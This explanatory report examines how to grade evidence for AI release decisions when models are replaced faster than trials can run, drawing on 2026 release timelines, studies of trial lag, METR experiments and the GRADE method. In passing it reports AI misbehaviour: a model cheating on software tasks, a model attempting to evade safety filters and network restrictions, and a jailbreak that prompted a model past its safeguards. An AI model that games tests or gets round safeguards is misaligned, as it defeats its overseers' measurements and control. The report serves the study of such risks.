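# Grading evidence for AI deployment decisions when models change faster than trials

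## The release decision and the evidence it needs

Evidence grading means rating how well a body of research supports a particular claim. Medicine and education both have formal grading systems that place randomized trials near the top. A randomized trial assigns people or tasks by chance to use or not use an intervention, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to it. Grading systems are hard to apply to AI because developers replace their models so quickly. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released new versions of its Opus model in February, April, May, July and September. A randomized trial takes one to two years from design to publication, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026).

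If a hospital had begun designing a trial of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released it, the results would come out between February 2027 and February 2028. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 ten weeks after Opus 4.6, on 16 April according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, and Opus 4.8 six weeks after that. GitHub (2026) set 1 September as the date for dropping Opus 4.6 from the models programmers can choose in its Copilot assistant, less than seven months after the model's release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 5 February 2027 as the earliest date for retiring the model from Anthropic's own service, about when the fastest trial would publish its results. Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that retirement takes away researchers' access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies.

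### The decision and who makes it

A deployment decision is a decision to release, restrict, update or withdraw an AI model or a product built on it. A partial calendar of 2026 for Anthropic and OpenAI shows that these decisions are often more complicated than yes or no.

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | General release |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected companies only |
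| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | General release |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Release to paying subscribers, with access for software developers to follow |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | General release |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General release of Fable; Mythos for trusted partners |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspension for all users after a US government order |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | Preview for a small group of customers cleared by the US government |
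| 1 July | Claude Fable 5 | Return to general release with a new safeguard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | General release |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | General release |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | General release of Fable; Mythos for vetted users |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | General release, with stricter safeguards than earlier Opus models |

Most of these decisions belonged to the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes the company's process (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests and release reasoning). Three specialist teams at Anthropic tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and a fourth team criticised their report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then chose the level of protection for the model's release. The evidence consisted of automated tests, attacks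 by outside experts, assessments by other organisations, and uplift trials, which measure how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task, including a dangerous one. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used internal and external attackers, and it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Neither company lists a randomized trial of benefit to users among the evidence it weighed.

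In June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on the model. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. The order barred access by foreign nationals, and because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models already on the market, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the Amazon report showed that the safeguards could be bypassed, but gave much less evidence about whether releasing Fable 5 had made anyone more dangerous.

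Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold GPT-5.6 back from most customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company ahead of a launch. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to design a scheme under which developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, but the scheme did not yet exist. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who saw an improvised licensing regime with no published criteria and no appeal. Nobody had said in advance what findings would be enough to release the model or to refuse its release. Even under the planned scheme, 30 days would allow time for benchmarks and attacks by expert testers, but not for a trial that follows patients or pupils.

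Buyers are the last group of deciders. The Bank of New York tried GPT-5.5 for some weeks before its release, alongside models from Anthropic and others. Its chief information officer told Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, that response quality and resistance to made-up answers both mattered to a regulated institution. A hospital or school faces a similar choice, but it wants accurate answers only as a means to healthier patients or pupils who learn more. Buyers must also decide again when a model is retired. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and users of Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days in November 2026. A hospital that had adopted Opus 4.5 because of a trial would have had that long to decide whether the result still held for a replacement.

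### Trials and the faster alternatives

The hospital in our example may want to know whether doctors diagnose better with the model. It randomly assigns 800 cases, half to doctors who use the model and half to a comparison group of doctors who work as usual. Doctors who choose to use AI may be younger, keener or more skilled than those who don't, and random assignment tends to spread such differences across both groups. The outcome is whatever the trial counts, here a correct diagnosis. If doctors with the model diagnose 78% of cases correctly and the others 70%, the estimated benefit is 8 percentage points.

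A second run of the same trial would give a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval expresses how much chance could have moved the result. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In this invented case the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/400), or about 3.1 points, so the interval runs from roughly 2 to 14 points. Over many repetitions, intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference about 95% of the time. The calculation allows for chance in which cases the trial included, but not for a change of model, so a very large trial of an old model can have a very narrow interval around a number that no longer applies.

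A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is much quicker, and a developer can run it on every new model before release. Benchmark scores carry chance error too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports that Opus 5 scored 52.3% in the company's own setup and 51.8% on the public leaderboard, with a standard error of up to 2 points, so the two figures agree. A bigger weakness is that a benchmark usually measures the model alone, while the hospital needs to know about a doctor working with the model, who may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Scores can also mislead when a model cheats. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in that series, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had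 tested in the same environment.

In expert testing, or red teaming, skilled people (and increasingly other AI systems) try to make the model do something it should not. One working bypass proves that the safeguards can be bypassed. Failure to find one is harder to interpret, because it depends on the attackers' skill and time. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack GPT-5.6 before release, but there is no natural way to convert that effort into a probability that the safeguards will hold.

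Monitoring tracks the model in actual use and can cover far more activity than any trial. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the model's effect from everything else that changed over the same months, and it detects only what the monitor can recognise. These limits are a serious handicap in measuring a benefit such as better diagnosis. For detecting rare, recognisable misbehaviour by the model itself, monitoring may still be the best method available, because it covers so much activity.

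### Showing a benefit and showing that a harm is rare

An efficacy claim is a claim that using a system improves a stated outcome compared with a stated alternative. The hospital's 8 points would support one. A safety claim is a claim that a stated harm will stay below a stated level if a system is released in a stated setting. Developers may present the support for it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety claims are usually harder to support than efficacy claims, because it is harder to show that a harm is absent or rare than that a benefit is present.

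If a harm occurs with probability *p* in each independent use, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when *n* exceeds about 3/*p*. A trial with 300 participants and no injuries is thus compatible with an injury rate of up to 1 in 100. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs around 30,000 harm-free uses. Monitoring can cover that many. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that attempts by the model to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, were found in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses from the company's internal use. That figure covers only detected attempts among Anthropic's own users. The calculation also assumes that future uses resemble past ones, but a person who wants to cause harm will look for the uses that produce it.

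A study that is too small makes a benefit harder to establish but can make a model look safe, because in both cases the interval around the estimated effect will probably include zero. From such a trial of a tutoring product, a cautious school will conclude that the benefit is unproven. From such an uplift trial on a dangerous task, a careless reader will conclude that the model gives no dangerous help. Safety claims should therefore be judged by the upper end of the interval, which is the largest harm consistent with the data.

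Some safety claims have no interval. Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, a threshold that would trigger further obligations. The model had already roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for ruling this out, so the company relied on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job, although some thought it might with better supporting software. Anthropic acknowledges that it is becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model has crossed its thresholds. Even if the employees answered honestly, a survey of 16 colleagues of the people making the decision is weak evidence for such an important claim.

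Conclusions about safety can also change without any new trial. In July, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as very low. By 1 September, it had raised the rating to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

### What counts as one version

In a drug trial, researchers can usually assume that every patient gets the same molecule. The equivalent for AI is the model version, which is one fixed set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) together with the settings, instructions, tools and safeguards it runs with. The version includes more than the weights because the other parts can change results a good deal.

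Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos will perform for vetted users, so a safety claim about one does not cover the other. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had the same underlying model as on 9 June, plus a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed each blocked request to Opus 4.8. If anyone had started a trial of Fable 5 as a programming aid in its first week, they would have needed to reassess it because of both the extra blocking and the use of Opus 4.8.

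Other components matter as much:

- **Tools.** In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its result when it ran in an experimental scaffold, the software that lets a model plan and act, in place of the standard one.
- **Instructions.** Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's consumer site, where a standing set of instructions includes safety guidance, than through the programming interface without them.
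- **Safeguards.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 found it somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests with safeguards off, and about level with them on.
- **Settings.** Developers could run Opus 4.6 at four levels of effort. From Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's interface rejects non-default values of temperature, a setting that controls randomness in the output, so a researcher who had fixed an unusual value in an earlier study cannot repeat that setup on a newer model.

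Even a published benchmark score may combine the work of several models. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, and when they intervened, Opus 4.8 finished the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finished the biology tasks. The software company Zapier ran a different benchmark without substitute models and counted every intervention as a failure, which lowered the score. Either choice is defensible. A buyer wants results for the version its staff will use, while someone judging dangerous capability wants results for the version with the fewest safeguards, in case the safeguards fail.

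Researchers often leave out the details needed to identify the system they tested. Among 58 randomized trials in medicine that named a model family, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half gave enough detail to determine which system the trial had tested. Readers of the other half cannot tell how much the tested version differs from the one on sale, or whether the difference matters.

### The question

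An evidence grade is the level of certainty a reviewer assigns to a body of evidence for one claim. If reviewers required a high grade for the exact version being released, then at the pace of 2026 they would approve models around the time developers withdraw them. Accepting any good trial of any earlier version would be faster, but reviewers could then approve a model using results from one that behaves differently. Developers already take an approach between these two. Anthropic judged Opus 5 largely by comparison with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability.

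The certainty required ought to depend on the stakes too, including whether the decision can be reversed. A school can stop a pilot at the end of term, and Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone because the model ran on servers it could control. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta does with Llama 4, cannot recall them. What grade of evidence should each decision require when the best available study tested an older model?

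## How far trials fall behind the models they test

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how old AI models are by the time medical research on them appears. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for papers on language models from January 2023 to June 2026, and found 11,628. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomized, controlled or prospective design that could support conclusions about clinical use. Of those, 208 were observational studies and only 84 were randomized trials.

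### Measuring the lag

Evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication. To calculate it, the researchers had a program search each paper's title and abstract for 53 model families, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and matched the newest family to a table of release dates. If a family had several releases, they used the latest one available when the paper came out. They could calculate a lag for 5,775 papers, about half the total.

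Mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen. Some of this rise was inevitable, because a model family that gets no new releases becomes one quarter older every quarter, so the lag in papers about it grows even if nobody is working more slowly. If the mix of families had stayed as it was in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters, growing by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the move to newer families cancelled 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753).

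A second survey suggests that the lag, measured in months, may have stopped growing. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from medicine and other fields, up to November 2026. The median age of the tested model more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then fell a little in 2026. But developers were replacing models faster. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor.

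Randomized trials test much older models than most other research does. The median trial in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data appeared seven quarters, or 21 months, after the release of the model it tested, and the middle half of trials ranged from 2 to 10 quarters. For preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, the median was one quarter. After adjustment for publication date, trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than other original studies did (95% confidence interval 3.62 to 5.63). The size of this difference depends on the method, though. It shrank to 1.57 quarters when the researchers compared means instead of medians, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

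### Model choice or trial length

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag mainly to which models people choose to test, not to how long trials take. They counted a model family as still being developed if it had at least one release in 2024 or later, and as discontinued otherwise. Among papers that named a family still being developed, randomized trials lagged only 0.02 quarters more than other designs (95% interval −0.50 to 0.55). But 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. If the researchers are right, a funder could close most of the gap by insisting on newer models, which is much easier than finding a faster way to follow patients.

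I'd be cautious here, because the data cannot carry that conclusion.

The key subgroup has only 22 trials, 11 of which tested GPT-4, and the researchers acknowledge that with so few they could detect only a large difference.

The dating rule is a bigger problem. If a team begins a trial of the original GPT-4 in early 2023 and publishes at the end of 2024, the model it tested is seven quarters old by then. But the study counts GPT-4o, released in the second quarter of 2024, as part of the GPT-4 family, so the recorded lag is only two quarters. A team that finished the same trial by mid-2023 would have a recorded lag of one quarter. The rule therefore hides most of the effect of trial length in the subgroup where the researchers looked for it. They describe the rule as conservative, which is true for the claim that lag is large, but it biases the comparison toward finding that trials are no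 slower than other studies.

A trial can count as testing a discontinued family because it took a long time, not because its team chose an old model. The last release of GPT-3.5 in the study's table dates from the first quarter of 2023, so a team that picked GPT-3.5 when it was new and then spent two years on the trial counts as having tested a discontinued family. The program also counted every mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, although OpenAI has since used newer models in ChatGPT. If a 2025 trial gave doctors ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and its abstract mentioned only ChatGPT, the study would record a model about two years old. Such vague naming is common. In one earlier review that Gabashvili reused, 210 of the 728 papers with a recorded model were listed only under an unspecified version of ChatGPT.

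Simple arithmetic also supports trial length as an explanation for the lag. If a trial takes one to two years, a team that chose the newest model on the first day would publish with a lag of four to eight quarters. The observed median is seven, so length alone could explain the typical trial. It probably doesn't explain the slowest 25% of trials, which had lags of 10 quarters or more. The teams behind those trials either chose old models or described newer ones badly.

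The missing papers add more uncertainty. The program found a model in the title or abstract of 69% of randomized trials but only 36% of preprints. If preprint authors are more likely to name a model in the abstract when it is new, these data exaggerate the contrast between preprints and trials.

There is evidence that trials fall behind partly because of which models researchers choose to test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate it. In the 746 scored papers that did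 give one, the gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the gap for the whole literature could be higher than 3.52 points.

Peer review seems to be a smaller cause. Among the journal articles in Gabashvili's sample that came out after a successor model and had usable submission records, 80.6% reached the journal when the successor was already out. The lag at submission reflects both the choice of an old model and the time the study took, and this figure doesn't separate them. After adjustment, Gabashvili found that studies with human assessors and studies with automated scoring tested models of about the same age. This gives some support to Bin Tareaf and colleagues, although scoring a model's answers by hand takes far less time than following patients.

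The choice of model and the length of the trial probably both contribute to the lag, but nobody has yet measured how much each does. Trial teams should start with the newest suitable model, but the results of a conventional trial would still be at least a year behind when published, unless its design allowed the model to change during the trial.

### Trials that do not identify their model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 50% of randomized trials left out the model version, compared with 17% of studies that test models against one another. These figures may be too low because the test accepted an access date or a single technical setting in place of the version. They may also be too high because the test covered only titles and abstracts, and some trials may give the version in their methods sections. Full texts do tend to disclose more. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning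 mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the mode was on, and still only 21.2% of full texts did.

A trial is much harder to reuse if it doesn't report which model version it tested. A hospital can most directly check whether an old result applies to a new model by running both models on the same cases, but it can't do that if "GPT-4" might mean the original model of March 2023, GPT-4o, or GPT-4.1 from 2025. If one trial finds that ChatGPT helps doctors and another finds that it doesn't, reviewers who combine trials may not be able to tell whether the two got different results from the same system or tested different ones.

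Trials that omit the model version are an easy problem to fix in future papers. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting trials of AI, already requires the version, and journals could refuse to consider a paper without it. Older trials are harder to correct, because the researchers may not have recorded which version they used.

### Losing the comparison group

Even a fast trial of a precisely identified model needs participants who will work without the model. The nonprofit METR has found such people increasingly hard to recruit.

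*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first experiment, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without generative AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tools, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because each programmer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between programmers affected the results less than they would have if each person had been in only one group.

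The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The researchers warned against generalizing from large, mature projects that the programmers knew very well, or from early-2025 tools to later ones. Still, the experiment is a good argument for having a comparison group, because the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The experiment was also quick, because tasks took two hours on average. The data came from February to June 2025, and the paper appeared in July.

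METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It brought back 10 of the original programmers, added 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, the researchers describe the new data as an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps. METR (2026) nevertheless published the estimates:

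| Experiment | Programmers | Hourly pay | Time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so chance could explain either apparent speed-up. But a larger sample would not have solved the main problem, which was that programmers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

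In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so the true saving is 20%. If the programmer withholds two of the four from the experiment, it will measure a saving of 12.5% on the remaining eight tasks. If the programmer withholds all four, it will measure no saving, however many similar programmers take part. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks people submit.

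Other problems affected the comparison after random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, which is plausible given which programmers and tasks were missing. It also thinks the lower pay contributed to the avoidance, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem higher pay could solve.

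METR has considered higher pay, shorter experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to one condition throughout. The last option would prevent programmers from picking tasks but would probably make recruitment harder, because some would have to give up AI completely.

A pilot in November 2026 avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison can help a company decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show whether either model is better than none. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had also been selling Fable 5.1 for three months.

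### Changing models and changing users

Researchers in other fields report similar trouble. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run or were running uplift trials, in subjects including biology, cybersecurity, medicine and software. They had approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the interviews can show that a problem occurs but not how often.

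A model can change during a trial without notice. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches every AI user in a trial at once, the comparison with the other group may still be fair, but the result applies to a product that changed over several months, not to any one model. If the update reaches some participants before others, people in the same group receive different treatments. Both problems are more likely in longer trials. A researcher who worked on a biology uplift trial, writing for METR (2026), adds that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

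Users change too, so a result can become outdated even when the model stays the same. The interviewee from an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model at first, but thought the same person might succeed at the task after six months of practice. Another interviewee said that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give different results because they would be more familiar with AI. The evidence is mixed. METR's first experiment found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, although that is a short period and the participants were already expert programmers.

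Users' learning is a serious concern for safety claims. One interviewee complained that people often confuse how well users can exploit a model today with how well they will exploit it a few years after release. A trial at launch measures only the first. Evidence that novices gain little help with a dangerous task at launch is therefore weak evidence about what practised users will be able to do with the same model later, especially if the developer has published the weights and can't withdraw them.

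Comparison groups are also increasingly contaminated by people who use AI when they are supposed to work without it. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the comparison group usually can't get the drug. If 30% of the comparison group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the group given it, a true gain of 20 percentage points will appear as 14. Like too small a sample, this error can hide a real benefit or make a dangerous model look safe. Interviewees suggested restricting laptops, monitoring participants, and letting them admit to cheating after the trial without penalty.

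Because AI is already widely used, researchers could compare each new model with whatever people use now. That is often the right comparison for a buyer, but it can hide a growing danger. If each of five successive models raises novices' success at a harmful task by 4 points over the one before, each trial will show a small effect even though the total increase is 20 points. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers need a fixed baseline as well as a current one to detect the total increase. The longer they wait to measure people without AI, the fewer they will find.

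## How medicine grades evidence

Doctors used to rank evidence mainly by study design, and textbooks often drew the ranking as a pyramid. Expert opinion and reports of single cases were at the bottom. The middle held case-control studies, which compare people who had an outcome with people who did not, and cohort studies, which follow treated and untreated people over time. Randomized trials were near the top, just under systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question. The ranking suited the evidence-based medicine movement of the 1990s. Cerrato and Halamka write in *Reexamining the Evidence Behind Evidence-Based Medicine, Part 1* that the movement's founders wanted doctors to rely less on intuition and unsystematic experience.

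A study's design alone is a poor guide to how far anyone should trust its result. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), the manual for the system that largely replaced the pyramids, describes a randomized trial of probiotics for Crohn's disease that had 11 patients. Four of the five who took probiotics went into remission, and so did five of the six who didn't. That result is compatible with probiotics cutting the chance of remission by almost half or raising it by more than half. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. A pyramid ranks this study below the probiotics trial because it had no comparison group, yet it gives a trustworthy rate of bowel perforation (0.85 per 1,000), since people who haven't had the procedure almost never suffer one.

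Work on a replacement began in 2000, when methodologists formed the GRADE Working Group (*What is GRADE?*). GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, and it is now the standard method for writing medical guidelines. After 20 years, its instructions were spread across many papers and some were out of date, so *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduced a shorter version, Core GRADE, in the BMJ.

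### From a question to a grade

Reviewers first state their question in four parts: the people, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For a hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant, these might be adults with an undiagnosed illness, doctors using a named model version, doctors working as usual, and a correct diagnosis. The reviewers then gather every relevant study and grade each outcome separately, because the same trials can provide stronger evidence for one outcome than for another. For example, knowing who had received the treatment could affect whether assessors recorded a mild stroke, but hardly whether they recorded a death.

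Evidence from randomized trials starts with a grade of high, and evidence from observational studies starts with a grade of low. The lower start allows for confounding, meaning differences between treated and untreated people that statistical adjustment may not remove. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a tool for judging bias in non-randomized studies that already covers confounding, can start observational evidence at high and then lower it for confounding, usually by two levels. Guyatt and colleagues say both routes should lead to the same final grade.

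There are four possible grades:

| Grade | What the reviewers think about the true effect |
|---|---|
| High | It is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | It is probably close to the estimate, but could be quite different |
| Low | It may be quite different |
| Very low | It is probably quite different |

Five problems can lower the grade, by one level or sometimes two.

Risk of bias concerns how researchers ran the studies. Reviewers check whether staff could foresee which group the next patient would join, whether patients and assessors knew who was getting the treatment, and whether many outcomes are missing. METR's second productivity experiment would probably lose a level here, because some programmers left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI. Reviewers can sometimes avoid lowering the grade by excluding the trials at high risk of bias, as they did in a review of corticosteroids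 for pneumonia. The excluded trials estimated that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, compared with one day in the low-risk trials.

Reviewers may lower the grade for inconsistency when results differ between studies and nobody can explain why. If they can explain the differences, they may not need to lower it. For example, trials of surgery to clear the carotid artery gave different results until reviewers separated patients with symptoms and severe narrowing, who benefited, from patients with no symptoms and moderate narrowing, who did not. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) recommends trusting such explanations more when they come from a short list written in advance. For trials of an AI product, the model version belongs on that list, but reviewers can test it only if researchers reported which version they used.

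Imprecision means that the confidence interval is too wide to settle the question. Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level if the interval crosses a threshold that would change the decision, and by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Because the same interval can give high certainty that a treatment does no great harm but low certainty that it helps, reviewers have to decide what they are rating their certainty about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a separate step.

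Publication bias means that published studies tend to show better results than the full set of studies. The US Food and Drug Administration held records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them positive. All but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Reviewers suspect publication bias when all the available studies are small and industry paid for most of them, which will often be true for a new AI product.

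The fifth problem is indirectness, the difference between the question researchers studied and the decision someone now has to make. It is the main problem with evidence about old model versions, so the report covers it in more detail below.

Reviewers can also raise the grade of observational evidence, for three reasons in the original system:

- The effect is large. A treatment that at least doubles or halves a risk can gain one level, and a fivefold change can gain two, because confounding seldom produces such big differences. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden death, which is enough for one level.
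- A larger dose has a larger effect. This can mislead, as it did when studies linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. Smoking was the cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.
- The likely confounding would have hidden the effect. Studies covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in non-profit ones, although the non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients.

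Core GRADE keeps only the first two. Neither is likely to help much with AI products in ordinary use. The 8-point gain in the hospital's hypothetical diagnosis trial multiplies correct diagnoses by only 1.11 and wrong ones by 0.73. If a hospital saw those changes in its monitoring data instead of a trial, the evidence would still be rated low.

### Indirectness

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) compares each of the four parts of the question a panel has to answer with the same part of the question the studies answered. A mismatch alone isn't enough to lower the grade. Reviewers have to judge how likely the mismatch is to change the size of the effect, and that likelihood depends on which part of the question differs.

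| Part of the question | Example of a mismatch | How likely reviewers are to lower the grade |
|---|---|---|
| People | Trials in adults, decision about children | Low |
| Intervention | Trials of an older device, decision about a newer one | Intermediate |
| Comparison | Trials against placebo when a good treatment exists | Substantial |
| Outcome | Trials measuring bone density, decision about fractures | High |

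The last row is about surrogate outcomes, quickly measured results that stand in for the ones that matter.

Medical devices also change faster than trials can test them, though more slowly than AI models do. Continuous glucose monitors, which track blood sugar in people with diabetes, reached the American market in the late 1990s with sensors that lasted a few days. Current sensors last for weeks or months, and some control an insulin pump. Guideline panels have either excluded studies of obsolete monitors or kept them and lowered the grade. Keeping them seems better when there is little other evidence, since Guyatt and colleagues prefer even very uncertain evidence to none. But this works only if readers can tell how the old device differed from current ones. Trials of cardiac rehabilitation described their programmes so badly that hospitals ended up running substantially different programmes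 from the ones shown to work. Poor description is also a reason to lower the grade.

How far experts lower a grade depends on what they know about the difference between the trial and the proposed use. Nobody lowers the grade of a statin trial because a doctor proposes giving the drug at night instead of in the morning. But a panel on avian influenza lowered the grade of good trials of antiviral drugs in seasonal influenza by two levels, because it thought the avian virus might respond much less.

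The comparison can also become out of date. A trial that compares doctors using AI with doctors using none provides only indirect evidence once most doctors use some AI, even if the hospital is buying the exact model tested.

Evidence about harm sometimes applies across diseases better than evidence about benefit. A steroid may help in one disease and not in another, but its side effects are likely to be similar in both, so panels on rare diseases borrow safety data from common ones and lower its grade by at most one level. This works because the drug is the same, so it doesn't support assuming that a new model version has the same harms as the old one.

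### Certainty and the strength of a recommendation

Schünemann and colleagues complain that earlier grading systems mixed up how good the evidence was with how firmly to act on it. GRADE separates these judgements. Andrews (2013) defines the strength of a recommendation as how confident one can be that an intervention's good consequences outweigh its bad ones. That depends on the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost.

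For some inoperable lung cancers, several randomized trials provide high-certainty evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average. But the chemotherapy makes patients ill, and some would reasonably refuse it, so a panel may recommend it only weakly.

Going the other way is harder. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, says that low certainty should lead to a conditional recommendation "under all but special circumstances". GRADE guidance lists five such circumstances:

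- The patient may die, and weak evidence suggests that the treatment helps.
- The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or a very high cost is not. The panel recommends against.
- Two options seem about equally good, and one is clearly less harmful.
- Two options are clearly about equally good, and one may be more harmful.
- A modest benefit is clear, but there may be a catastrophic harm. The panel recommends against.

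Four of the five involve avoiding a harm or a cost. So a panel using GRADE can strongly recommend against something without strong evidence of danger, provided it admits that the evidence is weak and explains why it is acting anyway.

A decision about covid drugs shows how quickly a panel can act in this way. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibodies reduced deaths, and a World Health Organization panel recommended them. Then the omicron variant arrived with a different spike protein, the part of the virus that the antibodies attach to, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized omicron much less well. No trial had tested them against the new variant. The panel decided that, although the drugs hadn't changed, the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and the drugs were very unlikely to work. It recommended strongly against them without waiting for a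 new trial.

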